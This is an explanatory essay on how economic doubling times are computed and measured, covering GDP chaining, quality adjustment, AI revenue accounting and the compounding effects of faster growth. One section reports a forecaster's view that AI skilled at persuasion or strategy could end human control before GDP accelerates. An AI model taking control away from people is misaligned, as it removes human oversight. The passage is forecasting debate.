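# Shorter doubling times of economic output and what they would mean for planning

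## How a doubling time is computed

The doubling time of an economy is the time its output takes to become twice as large. It gives the same information as a growth rate but is easier to compare with the term of a mortgage or the working life of a power station. World output now grows by about 3% a year, and at that rate it doubles in roughly 23 years.

Some economists and AI developers think that AI could greatly speed up economic growth. The question is what would change, especially for people who have to plan ahead, if output doubled every two years instead of every seven, or every three and a half years instead of every ten. Even doubling every seven or ten years is far faster than the world's current pace. A seven-year doubling takes growth of 10.4% a year, and no large economy is growing that fast today.

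### Output and growth rates

Output here means real GDP, which is the value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a period, with price changes removed. Only final goods and services are included, so that the flour a baker buys is not counted again in the price of the loaf. Removing price changes can make a large difference to the doubling time. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives growth at an annual rate of 6.2% in current dollars and 4.3% in real terms. At those rates, GDP would double in 11.5 years in current dollars and 16.5 years in real terms, with the difference due entirely to rising prices.

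GDP per person is real GDP divided by the population, and it grows more slowly than real GDP wherever the population is rising. Gross world product is the sum of all countries' output.

The annual growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity has grown from a year earlier. The American figures instead give quarterly growth "at an annual rate". A rate of 4.3% in this form means that output rose by about 1.06% from one quarter to the next, which would compound to 4.3% over four such quarters.

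If the percentage growth rate stays constant, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same amount of time. Growing from 100 to 200 takes as many years as growing from 200 to 400. Under faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

### The formula

Write the annual growth rate as a fraction g, so that 3% is 0.03. An economy of size Y grows in T years to Y(1 + g)^T. It has doubled when that equals 2Y. The Y cancels, which is why a large economy and a small one with the same growth rate have the same doubling time, and what remains is (1 + g)^T = 2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides and dividing gives

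T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. At 3% a year, T is 0.6931 / 0.02956, or 23.4 years. Solving the same equation for the growth rate gives

g = 2^(1/T) − 1

so a seven-year doubling needs 2^(1/7) − 1, which is 10.4% a year.

Growth can also be quoted as a continuous rate, which causes a good deal of confusion. An economy that grows 2.93% a month grows 41.4% in a year. The twelve monthly rates add up to only 35.2%, because each month's growth builds on the months before. As the year is divided into ever shorter steps, the sum falls toward 34.7%. This limit is the continuous growth rate r, at which growth compounds at every instant. It equals ln(1 + g), where g is the annual growth rate. The economy is the same size at the end of the year whichever rate is quoted. The doubling time is T = ln 2 / r.

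Economists like continuous growth rates because they can be added. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI developer Anthropic, assumes that without AI, US output per worker would grow at 1.67% a year and the labor force at 0.33%. Output would then grow at exactly 2% a year and double in 34.7 years, while output per worker would double in 41.5. Continuous rates can also be added across years, even when they vary, so a quantity has doubled once its yearly rates sum to 0.693.

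| Annual growth rate | Continuous growth rate | Doubling time (years) | Rule of 70 | Rule of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 35.0 | 35.0 | 36.0 |
| 3% | 3.0% | 23.4 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| 7.2% | 6.9% | 10.0 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 10.4% | 9.9% | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 15% | 14.0% | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 21.9% | 19.8% | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 26.2% | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 41.4% | 34.7% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

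The table includes a 30% row because economists who study AI and growth commonly use that rate as the threshold for explosive growth in world output.

Halving the doubling time doubles the continuous rate, from 9.9% to 19.8% in the table's rows for 7 and 3.5 years. The annual rate more than doubles, from 10.4% to 21.9%, because growth compounds within the year. Shortening the doubling time from seven years to two multiplies the continuous rate by 3.5 and the annual rate by about four.

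### The rules of 70 and 72

The last two columns of the table estimate the doubling time by dividing 70 or 72 by the percentage growth rate. This shortcut works because ln(1 + g) is very nearly g when g is small. Replacing ln(1 + g) with g in the formula makes T approximately 0.693 / g, or 69.3 divided by the percentage rate. People round 69.3 to 70 for convenience, or to 72 because 72 divides evenly by 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 12.

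Keeping one more term of the logarithm shows what the shortcut leaves out. Since ln(1 + g) is approximately g − g²/2, the doubling time in years is approximately

69.3 / (percentage rate) + 0.35

Dividing 69.3 by the percentage growth rate understates the doubling time by about a third of a year, almost regardless of the rate. This error is negligible for a doubling time of 35 years but amounts to a sixth of a doubling time of two years. Rounding 69.3 up offsets the error over a limited range of growth rates, so the rule of 70 is almost exact near 2% and the rule of 72 just below 8%. Neither rule is accurate at the growth rates needed for a two-year doubling. At 41.4% a year, the rule of 70 gives 1.7 years when the true figure is 2, and at 100% a year, it gives 0.7 years when output actually doubles in one.

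At high growth rates, the rule of 70 always underestimates the doubling time, T, which makes growth look faster than it is. Used in reverse, it underestimates the growth rate needed for a given doubling time. For a two-year doubling, dividing 70 by 2 gives 35% a year, but an economy growing by 35% a year takes 2.3 years to double. The 35% figure is very close to the correct continuous rate, 34.7%, because the formula T = 69.3 / (percentage rate) is exact for any continuous rate, and the rule of 70 differs from it by only 1%.

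### A published example: 15% a year and 4.5 years

Mixing the two conventions can produce figures that look like mistakes. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (2026), an interactive page of scenarios for the US economy, describes an extreme case in which annual growth reaches 15% and the economy doubles every 4.5 years. With 15% as an annual rate, the formula gives 4.96 years, nearly half a year longer.

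Rounding accounts for part of the gap. The technical report behind the page, by Korinek and colleagues, gives growth of 15.4% in that scenario, which as an annual rate means a doubling time of 4.84 years. The rest of the gap comes from how the report defines growth. A note under its table of results defines the growth rates as log changes over the twelve months to 2030. They are therefore continuous rates, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.154, or 4.50 years, so the published figure is right. (The rule of 70 applied to 15.4 also gives 4.5, so the page's figure could have come from either calculation.) In ordinary annual terms the scenario's growth rate is 16.6%, well above the 15% on the page.

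Another entry in the same table confirms this reading. Without AI, output grows from 100 in 2024 to 112.7 in 2030, which matches six years of growth at a continuous 2%. Annual compounding at 2% would give 112.6.

The report's text adds that incomes per person would double "every five years" if the final year's growth continued. Subtracting population growth of 0.33% from 15.4% leaves about 15.1%, which gives a doubling time of 4.6 years, so the "five years" is mostly the result of rounding rather than a third answer.

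Mistaking a continuous rate for an annual one adds the same third of a year to the doubling time as in the previous section. At 3%, the doubling time rises from 23.1 to 23.4 years, which is too small a difference to matter. At 15%, it rises from 4.6 to 5.0 years. It is worth checking which kind of rate was used for any published doubling time under about ten years.

### Where seven and ten years stand

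The International Monetary Fund (IMF) updated its forecasts in October 2026. The growth rates below come from the ABC News article *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and the formula gives the doubling times.

| Economy | Growth forecast for 2026 | Doubling time at that rate (years) |
|---|---|---|
| World | 3.1% | 22.7 |
| Advanced economies | 2.1% | 33.4 |
| United States | 2.3% | 30.5 |
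| Euro area | 1.1% | 63.4 |
| China | 4.5% | 15.7 |
| India | 7% | 10.2 |

India, the fastest-growing of the major economies, is close to a ten-year doubling. None is near seven.

The world's doubling time depends on how one adds up countries' output. *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook*, a World Bank commentary reposted by nl4worldbank, put the growth of world output in 2025 at 2.7%, which implies a doubling time of 26 years. The IMF's figure for that year is 3.5%, which implies 20 years. The World Bank's estimate is earlier, but weighting explains more of the gap. The World Bank converts each country's output at market exchange rates. The IMF's headline figure weights countries by what their incomes buy at home, which gives fast-growing poorer countries a bigger share of the total. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) also includes a separate baseline at market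 exchange rates. So "about 23 years" is a fair summary of the present pace on the IMF's weights, but somewhat overstates it on the World Bank's.

Output per person doubles even more slowly. According to the World Bank commentary, world GDP per person in 2025 was 10% above its level just before the pandemic. That is an average of 1.6% a year over six years, including the pandemic slump. At that rate, output per person doubles in about 44 years.

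Some economies have doubled their output in seven or ten years, mostly while catching up with richer ones. By 2008, thirteen economies had grown by an average of 7% a year or more for at least 25 years since 1950, which doubles output about every decade. Growth of 10% a year doubles it in about seven years. *Learning from double-digit growth experiences* (Werker, 2013) found 33 periods of eight years or longer since 1960 in which a country's real GDP grew by 10% or more a year. None of them were in South Korea, one of the best-known growth successes. The 10% is an average, so growth in some years could be lower, as Werker (2012) explained in a footnote to an earlier version. Over eight years, it amounts to total growth of at least 114%, so output at least doubled in every period.

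The same two numbers appear in the returns on US shares, which over the past century have averaged about 10% a year with dividends reinvested, or about 7% after inflation. A holding with all dividends reinvested thus doubled roughly every seven years in dollars and every ten in purchasing power. The economy as a whole grew much more slowly. Most shareholders spend part of their returns, and returns compound at the full rate only if the owner reinvests all of them.

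### One year's rate and a completed doubling

There are two ways to compute an economy's doubling time. One is to put the latest growth rate into the formula, which gives the time output would take to double if that rate held. The other is to find the date when output was half its present size and count the years since then. The doubling times in the table of forecasts are all of the first kind, and it is easy to read too much into them.

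A doubling time computed from a single quarter's growth is unstable. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts American growth rates of 0.1% in early 2025, 4% one quarter later, 0.2% at the end of that year and 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. These rates correspond to doubling times of nearly 700 years, 18 years, 350 years and 16 years, though the American economy did not change that drastically in eighteen months. To combine several quarters, one has to average the growth rates before converting them. The first two doubling times average about 355 years, but the average growth rate of those two quarters, about 2%, doubles output in about 34 years.

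Revisions to growth figures can also change the doubling time by years. The BEA first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4% and a month later at 4.3%, which cut the implied doubling time from 20.7 years to 16.5. The BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) reported second-quarter growth of 1.5%, which implies a doubling time of 47 years. The agency has since raised that figure to 2.2%, or 32 years. Growth may not stay at 4.3%. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites an estimate of 2.9% for the following quarter, based on the data available by late November, which would bring the doubling time back to 24 years.

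The doubling time is this sensitive when growth is slow because a small change in the rate is then a large fraction of it. Output doubles in about 28 years at 2.5% growth and in about 20 years at 3.5%. The IMF raised its forecast of world growth for 2026 from 3.0%, in its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026), to 3.1%, and even that change shortens the doubling time by eight or nine months. At 41.4% growth, an extra half point shortens it by only about a week. A forecaster who is unsure of the growth rate by half a point can therefore estimate the doubling time quite precisely for a very fast-growing economy, but far less precisely for a slow-growing one.

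A completed doubling averages out yearly swings in growth. World growth averaged 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, according to IMF figures that the investment firm NCB Capital Markets summarized in *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth in the Fallout from Iran War* (2026). Twenty years at that rate multiply output by 2.07, so output doubled within the period, in about 19 years. The period includes 2009, when world output shrank slightly and that year's rate alone would have given no doubling time. The forecast for 2026 implies a doubling time of 22.7 years, but one year's growth cannot show whether the difference reflects a lasting slowdown or a single year of war and expensive oil.

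The second method lags when growth is speeding up, because a completed doubling reflects average growth over a long past period. Anthropic's extreme scenario shows how much the answers can differ. In that model, output at the start of 2030 is 40% above its mid-2026 level. The continuous growth rate averages 9.6% over those three and a half years, which gives a doubling time of 7.2 years, while the last twelve months alone give 4.5 years. By 2030 the yearly rates have added up to 0.336 of the 0.693 required for a doubling, and the remaining 0.357 takes another 2.3 years if growth then holds at 15.4%. Output therefore reaches twice its mid-2026 level in the spring of 2032, after 5.8 years. A reader who applied the 4.5-year doubling time from mid-2026 would expect output to be 71% higher by 2030, rather than 40%.

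## What exactly is doubling: output, prices, market value or capability

People who say AI will make the economy double quickly do not always mean real GDP. News about AI more often concerns share prices, company sales or test results, and any of these can double while real output hardly changes. Nominal GDP can also double this way, since it values output at current prices.

| Quantity | What it measures | How it can double while another stays put |
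|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | Final output at the prices of the day | Every price doubles and nobody produces anything more. Real GDP stays the same. |
| Real GDP | Final output with price changes removed | Firms make twice as much of everything and sell it at half the price. Nominal GDP stays the same. |
| Market value of assets | What buyers would pay today for a claim on future income | Investors come to expect faster growth in a company's profits. This year's output stays the same. |
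| Company revenue | A company's sales before any costs | A shop that sold goods for others at a 50% commission starts to record the full price. Its customers buy no more than before. |
| AI capability or use | Test scores, the length of the tasks a system can complete, or the amount of text it processes | Users send twice as many requests at half the price. Revenue stays the same. |

### How statisticians build real GDP

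Most data on output come in dollars rather than physical units. To estimate quantities, statisticians divide spending by a price index, which gives the price of a good relative to its price in a reference year, set at 100. In an example from the BEA's handbook, people spend $14 on a good whose index is 112, so the quantity is $12.50 in reference-year prices.

Combining several goods is harder because their prices change by different amounts, so there is no single rate of inflation to remove, as Moulton (2003) explained in *Working with Chain-type Aggregates*. In an example from the BEA, people buy 10 apples at 20 cents and 30 oranges at 10 cents in year 1, then 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents in year 2. The quantity of fruit grows by 20% at year 1 prices and by 5.9% at year 2 prices. Both calculations are correct, but if growth continued at those rates, the quantity would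 double in 3.8 years by the first and 12.1 years by the second.

The BEA takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, √(1.200 × 1.059), which gives growth of 12.7%. Economists call this a Fisher index. The BEA calculates one for each pair of neighboring years and multiplies the results together, which is called chain-weighting. Before 1996, it valued the output of every year at the prices of a single base year. It moved the base year forward about every five years, and each move changed the growth rates for past years.

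Measuring output at fixed prices can make steady growth look like acceleration. The San Francisco Fed letter *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002) describes an economy that produces 10% more computers every year and a constant number of oranges. If people always split their spending equally between the two, chain-weighted output grows about 5% a year and doubles roughly every 14 years. At year 1 prices, growth also starts at 5%, but it climbs toward 10% as computers make up more of output at those prices. After twenty years it has reached 8.7%, which implies a doubling time of 8.3 years, even though computer production is still growing 10% a year and orange production is still constant.

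### When one good becomes a hundred times cheaper

AI might make some services extremely cheap and leave others as expensive as before. Imagine an economy of 100 workers, each paid $1 a day, who produce only computing and nursing care. At first a worker can make one unit of either in a day, so both cost $1, and half the workers do each job. Over the next twenty years, a computing worker's daily output rises a hundredfold, or 26% a year, while a nurse still provides one unit a day. People end up buying twenty times as much computing. That takes only 10 workers, so the other 40 computing workers become nurses.

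| | Computing, start | Computing, end | Care, start | Care, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1 | $0.01 | $1 | $1 |
| Units a day | 50 | 1,000 | 50 | 90 |
| Spending a day | $50 | $10 | $50 | $90 |

Nominal GDP is $100 a day at both dates. How much real GDP has grown depends on the prices used to add up the two goods.

| Prices used | Output at the end, as a multiple of the start | Average annual growth | Doubling time (years) |
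|---|---|---|---|
| First year's prices | 10.9 | 12.7% | 5.8 |
| Chain-weighted each year | 3.4 | 6.4% | 11.3 |
| Last year's prices | 2.0 | 3.5% | 20.3 |

Measured growth is smallest at the last year's prices because a unit of computing costs only a cent that year, so the twentyfold increase in computing adds less than $10 a day. Most of the measured growth comes from the extra nursing.

The chain-weighted average also hides a slowdown. Growth falls from 11.9% in the first year, a doubling time of about six years, to 2.5% in the twentieth, a doubling time of about 29 years. Computing improves as fast at the end as at the beginning, but chain-weighting multiplies each good's growth by roughly its share of spending, and computing's share has fallen from 50% to 10%.

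That share fell because people bought more computing when it became cheap, but not a hundred times more. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of quantities bought when the ratio of prices changes by 1%. It is about 0.52 in the example. Korinek and colleagues assume 0.5 for the tasks that make up US output, though they note that published estimates range from below one to above one. Spending shifts toward whatever stays expensive when the elasticity is below one, but it would shift toward the good that was getting cheaper if the elasticity were above one, and measured growth would speed up. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth depends on whether the elasticity is above or below one.

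Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, uses a similar example in which brass becomes ten times cheaper and the price of apples stays the same. Output triples at the old prices and grows by 36% at the new ones. He concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, and that its smooth history is therefore poor evidence that AI will progress smoothly. He used fixed recent prices, although he knew that the BEA had moved to chaining. Chaining weakens his point somewhat because it gives a good its full weight while people still spend a lot on it, which is why output in the nursing example grows 3.4-fold rather than doubling.

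One commenter replied that the low weight is correct, since people who have plenty of a good gain little from an extra unit. That seems right if the goal is to measure how much better off people are. But it does not make GDP a good measure of how fast technology is changing, which was Wentworth's concern.

### What GDP leaves out

If a price index misses an improvement in quality, it overstates inflation and understates growth, so the measured doubling time is too long. Adjusting for quality can make a large difference. In the US consumer price index, the price of a machine equivalent to a standard 2005 computer fell by three quarters by 2018, although few buyers by then would have wanted one (Taylor 2026, *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?*).

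Statisticians have two main ways of adjusting prices for quality. A matched-model index follows the price of the same product from one period to the next. A hedonic index uses regression to estimate what buyers pay for each characteristic, such as speed, so it can compare an old product with a better new one. The two methods give very different results for AI services because developers tend to release better models rather than cut the prices of existing ones. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied prices per token (the small chunks of text that models process) from January 2025 to July 2026. The price fell at a continuous rate of 7% a year by the matched-model index and 51% by the hedonic index. If spending stayed constant, the output of AI services would double in ten years by the matched-model index and in less than a year and a half by the hedonic one. *The Economic Depreciation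 of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a wider gap, with annual price falls of 14% and 71%.

Yet Zhu could not establish any fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task. A newer model may use many more tokens to do the same job. The unit therefore matters as much as the statistical method, especially when trying to include AI in GDP. In *Measuring the AI economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate total American AI production. By their estimates, spending on computing for AI grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, raw computing capacity by over 200%, and quality-adjusted output by over 2,000%. The same industry therefore has a doubling time of at most nine and a half months by spending, at most seven and a half months by capacity, and less than three months by quality-adjusted output.

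The AI industry is still small in dollars. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, put it at about $250 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.8% of US GDP. But if its output grew by 2,000% in a year, the increase, at the earlier year's prices, would equal about 16% of that year's GDP. That is some seven times the growth the IMF expects for the whole US economy in 2026. Chain-weighting would give a lower figure, because it also uses the later year's much lower prices for AI. Neither figure can simply be added to GDP growth, because businesses buy much of what AI produces as an input, and GDP includes that part only through what they go on to sell.

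A price index can include a new product only once people are buying it, so it misses the gain from being able to buy the product at all. This also makes the measured doubling time too long, especially if the product is free from the start.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure the value of AI chatbots to their American users, most of whom pay nothing. They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the answers, they estimated an average value of $124.50 a month in March 2026. The median was only about $11, so a minority of keen users accounts for most of the total. The average, multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, gives $172 billion a year. Worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was about $14 billion in 2025.

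An update on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page puts the value at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The $67 billion increase is about 0.2% of US GDP. Adding it to growth of 2.3% would shorten the US doubling time from 30 years to about 28. The survey answers are hypothetical, and their $500 ceiling means they cannot capture the highest values, but even an estimate several times larger would leave the United States far from a ten-year doubling.

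Unpaid work at home can bias the doubling time in either direction. A restaurant meal adds more to GDP than a home-cooked one, so if families start buying meals they used to cook, GDP grows faster than the amount of cooking, and the doubling time looks too short. If people use a chatbot to write a will or prepare a tax return instead of paying someone, GDP falls even though they get the same result, and the doubling time looks too long.

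GDP can also lag behind a new technology. Firms may spend years retraining staff and reorganizing work before they produce more, and statisticians do not count most of that effort as investment. The measured doubling time is therefore too long at first and too short later, when the returns arrive.

Better surveys and price indices could in principle fix all of these problems. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, describes one that they could not fix. Suppose an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had otherwise, and music as well. But as food becomes plentiful, they value additional food less and less, and almost all spending eventually goes to music. Real GDP growth falls toward 1%, and the doubling time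 rises from 14 years toward 70, even though everyone is better off. If AI produced a stream of new goods whose supply grew slowly at first, it could transform daily life without explosive growth in GDP.

### Asset values and company revenue

The price of a share or a building depends on the income that its owner expects to receive. An investor marks down each future payment to its value today, using a yearly discount rate, and adds up the results. If the next yearly payment is D, payments grow at a rate g forever and the discount rate is r, the sum is

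V = D / (r − g)

as long as r is greater than g. With a payment of $5, a discount rate of 7% and expected growth of 2%, the asset is worth $100. If investors come to expect growth of 4.5%, its value doubles to $200 the same day. The value also doubles if expected growth stays at 2% and the discount rate falls to 4.5%. In neither case does anyone produce anything more. Faster growth across the whole economy would probably raise interest rates as well, which would offset some of the gain.

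A doubling in the value of AI companies shows that investors expect more income, and they may be wrong. The companies' revenue is closer to production, but it can also mislead. In September 2026, many news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, which is recent sales projected over a full year, was $70 billion. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the figure was about $50 billion by the company's own accounting.

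The gap came from sales through partners. When a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, OpenAI's rival Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share. Some investors wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's, and the $70 billion was meant to provide one. Mills notes that both methods comply with US accounting rules.

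Counting OpenAI's revenue on the broader basis raises it by 40%, about half a doubling. Anyone who used the narrower basis one year and the broader one the next would find a doubling time of about two years, even if the company had sold nothing more. Investors watch annualized revenue closely as a sign of demand, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Shares in AI companies fell after the lower figure came out (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*), although OpenAI's customers were using its models just as much as the day before.

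A company's contribution to GDP is its value added, not its revenue, even when revenue is measured consistently. Value added is revenue minus the cost of what the company buys from other firms and uses up in production. Suppose a power company sells $20 of electricity to a cloud company, which sells $70 of computing to an AI developer, which sells $100 of subscriptions to households. Their revenues add up to $190, but their total value added is $20 + $50 + $30, or $100, the amount the households paid.

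Goldman Sachs found a similar gap in actual figures, according to Slashdot's *AI's Economic Boost Isn't Showing Up in US GDP, Goldman Says*. Annual revenue at American AI infrastructure suppliers had risen by $400 billion since 2022. Goldman estimated that AI had raised real economic activity by about $160 billion, of which only about $45 billion appeared in official GDP. The revenue increase therefore overstates AI's contribution to output by a factor of two and a half based on Goldman's estimate, and nearly nine based on official GDP.

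### Can GDP show when transformative AI has arrived?

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some forecasters define it as AI that could double world output in four years, which requires growth of 19% a year. Others use GDP to describe the speed of the change, asking whether output will double over four years before it first doubles in one year.

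Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, argues against both uses. He thinks the point of no return, when people lose most of their power to affect how things turn out, matters most for reducing the dangers of AI. Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but they might require different abilities and follow them after different delays. An AI system that was very good at persuasion or strategy might be enough to end human control, while faster growth in world output might have to wait until robots and driverless vehicles had spread across many countries. Kokotajlo does not claim to know which would come first, but he sees little reason to expect them at the same time.

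Kokotajlo offers the European conquests as a precedent. By 1700, European powers dominated the oceans and ruled much of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but world output was still close to its old trend, and its growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy. It is a loose one because the conquerors' ships and guns were not the machines that later sped up growth.

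The AI researcher Paul Christiano was not persuaded, because he expects companies to develop and deploy AI products much faster than they did earlier technologies. Economic growth could then speed up in the months or years before much more capable systems arrive. The main dispute is thus over how long deployment takes. Measurement problems support Kokotajlo's view, because free services, slow reorganization and shrinking spending shares could all delay any sign of the technology in GDP even after it was widely used.

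The best reason to use GDP anyway is that many plans depend on it directly. Tax receipts, wages and the burden of public debt all move with GDP, whether or not it captures the value of a chatbot. GDP also puts very different forecasts on one scale. Korinek and colleagues use it to compare scenarios in which AI raises US output in 2030 by 1.6%, 8.3% or 32%, and match each to published predictions made with different methods. Statistical agencies publish GDP on a regular schedule and independently of AI developers, so forecasters can use it to settle bets.

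Trammell also accepts that higher GDP generally goes with greater prosperity, both across countries and across periods in one country's history. His doubts are about using GDP to compare possible futures with different technologies. For some purposes he would use other measures, such as energy consumption for the physical scale of an economy. *Counting AI*, a Brookings Institution paper, recommends adding separate accounts for AI to the national statistics, including the time households spend using it. Without such accounts, test results and usage data are likely to signal a major change in AI earlier than GDP does, but a finance ministry still needs GDP to estimate tax revenue.

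## How a shorter doubling time compounds

An economy with a doubling time of T years completes t/T doublings in t years, so its output grows by a factor of

2^(t/T)

Halving the doubling time fits twice as many doublings into the same period, which squares the growth factor. With a seven-year doubling time, output grows about 2.69-fold in ten years. With a doubling time of three and a half years, it grows 2.69 × 2.69, or about 7.2-fold. Shortening the doubling time from seven years to two raises the growth factor to the power of 3.5, so output grows 32-fold in ten years.

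| Doubling time (years) | Growth factor after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.4 (3% a year) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 19.5 |
| 3.5 | 7.2 | 52 | 380 |
| 2 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |

The gap between two growth paths also compounds. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one doubles every two years and the other every seven. The faster one completes half a doubling a year and the slower one a seventh, so the ratio of their sizes doubles every 2.8 years. The faster economy is 28% larger after one year, 12 times as large after ten, and nearly 1,700 times as large after thirty. With doubling times of three and a half and ten years, the ratio doubles every 5.4 years and reaches 48 after thirty years. A wrong guess about the doubling time might therefore leave next year's budget usable, but it would make a thirty-year plan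 unusable.

### What those levels would mean per person

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study of long-run growth for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, puts world output in 2019 at about $74 trillion in 1990 prices. That is about $9,500 for each of some 7.8 billion people, compared with about $24,000 per person in the United States in 1990. The next table multiplies $9,500 by the growth factors above, assuming that the population stays the same.

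| Doubling time (years) | Output per person after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $19,000 | $38,000 | $76,000 |
| 7 | $26,000 | $69,000 | $185,000 |
| 3.5 | $69,000 | $500,000 | $3.6 million |
| 2 | $300,000 | $9.7 million | $310 million |

With a seven-year doubling time, world output per person would pass the American average of 1990 within ten years. With a two-year doubling time, it would reach $9.7 million a year after twenty years. People could not spend all of that, because an economy growing so fast would probably reinvest a large share of its output. They also would not have a thousand times as much of everything. As in the example of computing and nursing, real GDP can grow this much only if people keep spending heavily on the goods whose supply is growing fastest.

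The bottom right figure is hard to take seriously as a forecast. Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BCE with output of $1.6 billion, or 4 million people living on $400 a year each. By 2019, output had grown about 46,000-fold, which is 15.5 doublings. Thirty years of two-year doublings would add another 15.

Energy is one reason to doubt that growth could continue at this rate for so long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts humanity's energy use at about 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, so energy use could grow about 10,000-fold before it equaled that amount. If energy use grew in proportion to output, this would take about 27 years with a two-year doubling time and 93 years with a seven-year doubling time.

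Materials could run short much sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar plants covering less than 2% of the oceans could supply 100 times today's energy. An economy doubling every two years would need that much after 13 years. With present designs, the plants would contain about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the world's known and estimated undiscovered resources. The Earth's crust holds far more copper at lower concentrations, and they expect better mining or substitute materials to fill the gap. They see these figures as evidence of how far industry could still expand, which is fair if there is no deadline, but an economy growing at this pace would need the mines ready in 13 years.

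Output can grow faster than energy use if each unit of output takes less energy to produce, and solar farms in space could raise the energy supply a billion-fold. Yet a billion-fold increase is only 30 doublings, which would take sixty years at one doubling every two years. Growth with a two-year doubling time could last a decade or two, but it could hardly be permanent.

### When growth speeds up gradually

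The tables assume that growth moves to its new rate immediately. If the continuous growth rate instead rises in a straight line over ten years, from 9.9% (a seven-year doubling time) to 34.7% (a two-year doubling time), it averages 22.3% a year. That adds up to 2.23 over the decade, so output grows by a factor of e^2.23, or about 9.3. An immediate change would make output grow 32-fold, although the economy ends the decade growing at the same rate in both cases. With the gradual rise, the first three doublings take 4.5, 2.8 and 2.3 years.

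A ten-year rise in a straight line has the same effect on later output as a sudden change halfway through.

| Path | Growth factor after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-year doubling throughout | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Two-year doubling from the start | 32 | 1,024 |
| Straight-line rise in the growth rate over ten years | 9.3 | 297 |
| Sudden change to a two-year doubling after five years | 9.3 | 297 |
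| Sudden change to a two-year doubling after ten years | 2.7 | 86 |
| Three-and-a-half-year doubling from the start | 7.2 | 52 |

Averaging the two doubling times instead of the growth rates would give only 4.7-fold growth over the decade, about half the right answer. The result also depends on what "gradual" means. If the doubling time itself fell in a straight line from seven years to two, output would grow 5.7-fold, because the economy would spend more of the decade growing slowly.

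The date of a change can matter as much as the final growth rate. Each year of delay in moving from a seven-year to a two-year doubling lowers output at every later date by 22%, and the economy never makes up the loss unless it later grows even faster. If one economy moves to a three-and-a-half-year doubling today, and another of the same size keeps a seven-year doubling for ten years before moving to a two-year doubling, the first stays ahead for more than 16 years. If a planner is certain that two-year doublings are coming but knows their starting date only to within ten years, the highest and lowest possible levels of output after that window differ by a factor of 12.

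### Starting with the level

Growth rates are hard to picture, so the economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise forecasters to first estimate how much richer people will be in, say, 15 years, and then work out the growth rate. If people will be F times as rich after t years, the annual growth rate is F^(1/t) − 1.

| Output in 15 years, as a multiple of today's | Annual growth rate | Doubling time (years) | Multiple after 30 years at the same rate |
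|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7% | 15.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.6% | 9.5 | 9 |
| 5 | 11.3% | 6.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 16.6% | 4.5 | 100 |
| 181 | 41.4% | 2.0 | 32,768 |

Growth of only 4.7% a year makes people twice as rich in 15 years. At 16.6% a year, they become ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Moll and Imas, who argue that double-digit growth is unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, bet that most people would choose lower growth rates if they started with how rich people would become, though they don't report having tested this.

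These are average rates, and Moll and Imas point out that if growth starts slowly, it has to be faster later. Suppose growth is 2% today and the continuous rate rises in a straight line for 15 years. Annual growth has to reach 7.5% by the end of that period for output to double, and 33% for output to grow tenfold, which is above the usual threshold for explosive growth.

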